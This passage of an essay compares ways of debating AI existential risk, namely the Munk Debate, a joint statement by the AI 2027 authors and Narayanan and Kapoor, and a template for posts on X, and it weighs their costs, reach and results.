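Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that the threat was real, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, and the organizers collected the final votes by email (von Wendt, 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*). They first reported that 61% agreed, and later 64%. The skeptics won because both counts showed a shift toward their side.

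Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people replied. If 400 did, chance could have moved the result by almost five percentage points in either direction, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. Even a perfect count would show only the net change, because people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. The safest conclusion is that the debate didn't produce a large net shift in opinion.

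LeCun and Mitchell also reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. A listener could reject either argument and still vote with them, so the result doesn't show which argument was convincing. Von Wendt, who had expected the safety side to win easily, speculated that this division helped the skeptics by making LeCun look moderate.

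A LessWrong writer on the safety side identified five ways the speakers had talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognize the risk so that they would solve it. This is like arguing about whether fire threatens a city with a good fire department. All four speakers also digressed to discuss how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though people would call an asteroid an existential threat even if it were due in 2123.

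The other three problems were less technical. Both sides mixed their arguments with hints about which people were sensible, and both strayed into discussing policy. Mitchell also said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a claim that could be true however large the risk is.

The same writer then suggested some cruxes. LeCun's was whether his proposed design would produce obedient AI, because if it wouldn't, there might be no good AI to stop the bad AI. Mitchell's was partly whether anyone can be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away. As with the 2019 Facebook thread, a reader described the dispute more clearly than the speakers had.

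The written discussion afterwards also led to a correction. Von Wendt had listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio replied in the comments that the range was for the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Von Wendt thanked him and fixed the error.

### Statements that opponents write together

Opponents can also try to write something that both sides would sign. The best example, which Asterisk published on November 12, 2025, lists 11 points on which the *AI 2027* team agrees with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. At the workshop a few months earlier, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors had failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

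The most valuable part of the statement is probably its definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. This definition let the *AI 2027* team accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. It also let Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view would have failed if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

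The narrower question that remains is how soon strong AGI will arrive. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will need slow feedback from real-world use and can't be developed in a laboratory alone. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Readers therefore know what event would make Narayanan and Kapoor doubt their position, which is rare in arguments on X.

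In the Asterisk text, the two teams agree on some points that would surprise readers who know them only as opposing camps. They all say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI must not control critical systems. They also agree that very rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Other points in the statement are mild, perhaps because every author had to accept them. For example, hardly anyone who follows the subject would dispute that AI will be at least as important as the internet. One reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The statement contains no answer, although its authors were working on measurements that might help provide one.

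Public argument contributed to the joint statement, mostly indirectly. Members of the two teams had already debated three times, and the *AI 2027* team had written a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims. It mocks the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare by citing a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. The reply also challenged them on self-improvement, which they had barely discussed, and each side explains its position on that question in the statement.

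These exchanges showed there was a disagreement worth investigating and taught each team the other's arguments. But the statement credits Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, with bringing the group together. He wrote the first draft after talking to the others at a conference, the workshop and elsewhere, and they revised it until it represented their views. The statement doesn't credit social media with any part in this.

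### A template for X

Rob Bensinger tried to bring some structure to debate on X. He thought people there were too concerned with whether someone was a "doomer" or an accelerationist, and wanted more concrete claims and probabilities. He made an image with blanks for a person's views on several questions about AI, posted his own answers and encouraged regular users to share theirs. Another user, Tetraspace, turned the image into a web page.

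Such a template might have prevented Bensinger's own misreading of William MacAskill, but readers can misinterpret numbers too. Someone who puts the risk at 80% may read an estimate of 5% as a sign of complacency, even though MacAskill apparently considered a 5% risk unacceptable.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people filled in the image or studied whether their later arguments improved. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum received 25 points and no comments, but this is a poor measure because Bensinger designed the image for X. The image would be more useful with another blank asking what would make the person halve or double their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute needed moderators and weeks of calls to get good answers to that question, but even a bad answer would give Ana something to ask Ben about.

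### Comparing the formats

| Format | Cost | Speed | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute project | Roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, plus staff | Eight weeks; report the following year | 22 people, then readers of a long report | Good understanding of opponents; estimates barely moved |
| Munk Debate | Four speakers and a stage | One event | Live audience and online viewers | Small, unreliable shift towards the skeptics |
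| Joint statement | Two-day workshop, other meetings and several drafts | About four months after the workshop | Readers of an online magazine | 11 points of agreement; long-run dispute remains |
| Bensinger's template | Probably minutes per person | Immediate | Anyone who sees the post | Unknown |
| Hadfield-Menell and Habryka on X | Several days of two researchers' time | Immediate | X users, then readers of the collected posts | One partial change of view; more ill feeling |

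The slow formats produced the clearest accounts of what people disagreed about, but none of them could have corrected the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems within hours. They also needed someone to organize them. AI may make that work easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have already used it to help opposing psychologists work together.

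Formality alone doesn't seem to help. LeCun and Bengio argued in both the 2019 Facebook thread and the Munk Debate, and the thread went deeper. Online, they had time to write at length, and Bengio could summarize the disagreement and ask the others whether he had it right. On stage, they had a professional moderator, a strict timetable and an audience to win over. The institute's project and the joint statement were more like the thread because participants could think before they answered and there was no vote.

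### Who agrees to take part

People who join a structured debate differ from those who argue in threads, so the format may not explain all of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute paid its participants and chose them partly because they cooperated well. Everyone who signed the joint statement was willing to revise it with opponents. Many people who post insults about "doomers" would refuse to take part in such a debate, and some would not be invited.

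Research on adversarial collaboration has the same problem. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) wrote to 87 scholars who had taken part in such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 replied. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because they had to negotiate every choice of method, but they reported little personal conflict and thought the results were very good. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied. If the worst quarrels ended projects early, the survey would have missed them.

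Even among those who finished, changes of mind were limited. One told Isch and colleagues that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

The choice of participants could also make structured debate look less persuasive than it is. The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, and many had already thought about the subject for years. Undecided people might have changed their views more. With a moderator and a private forum, Hadfield-Menell and Habryka might have reached their technical disagreement by the second call, or one of them might have quit before then.
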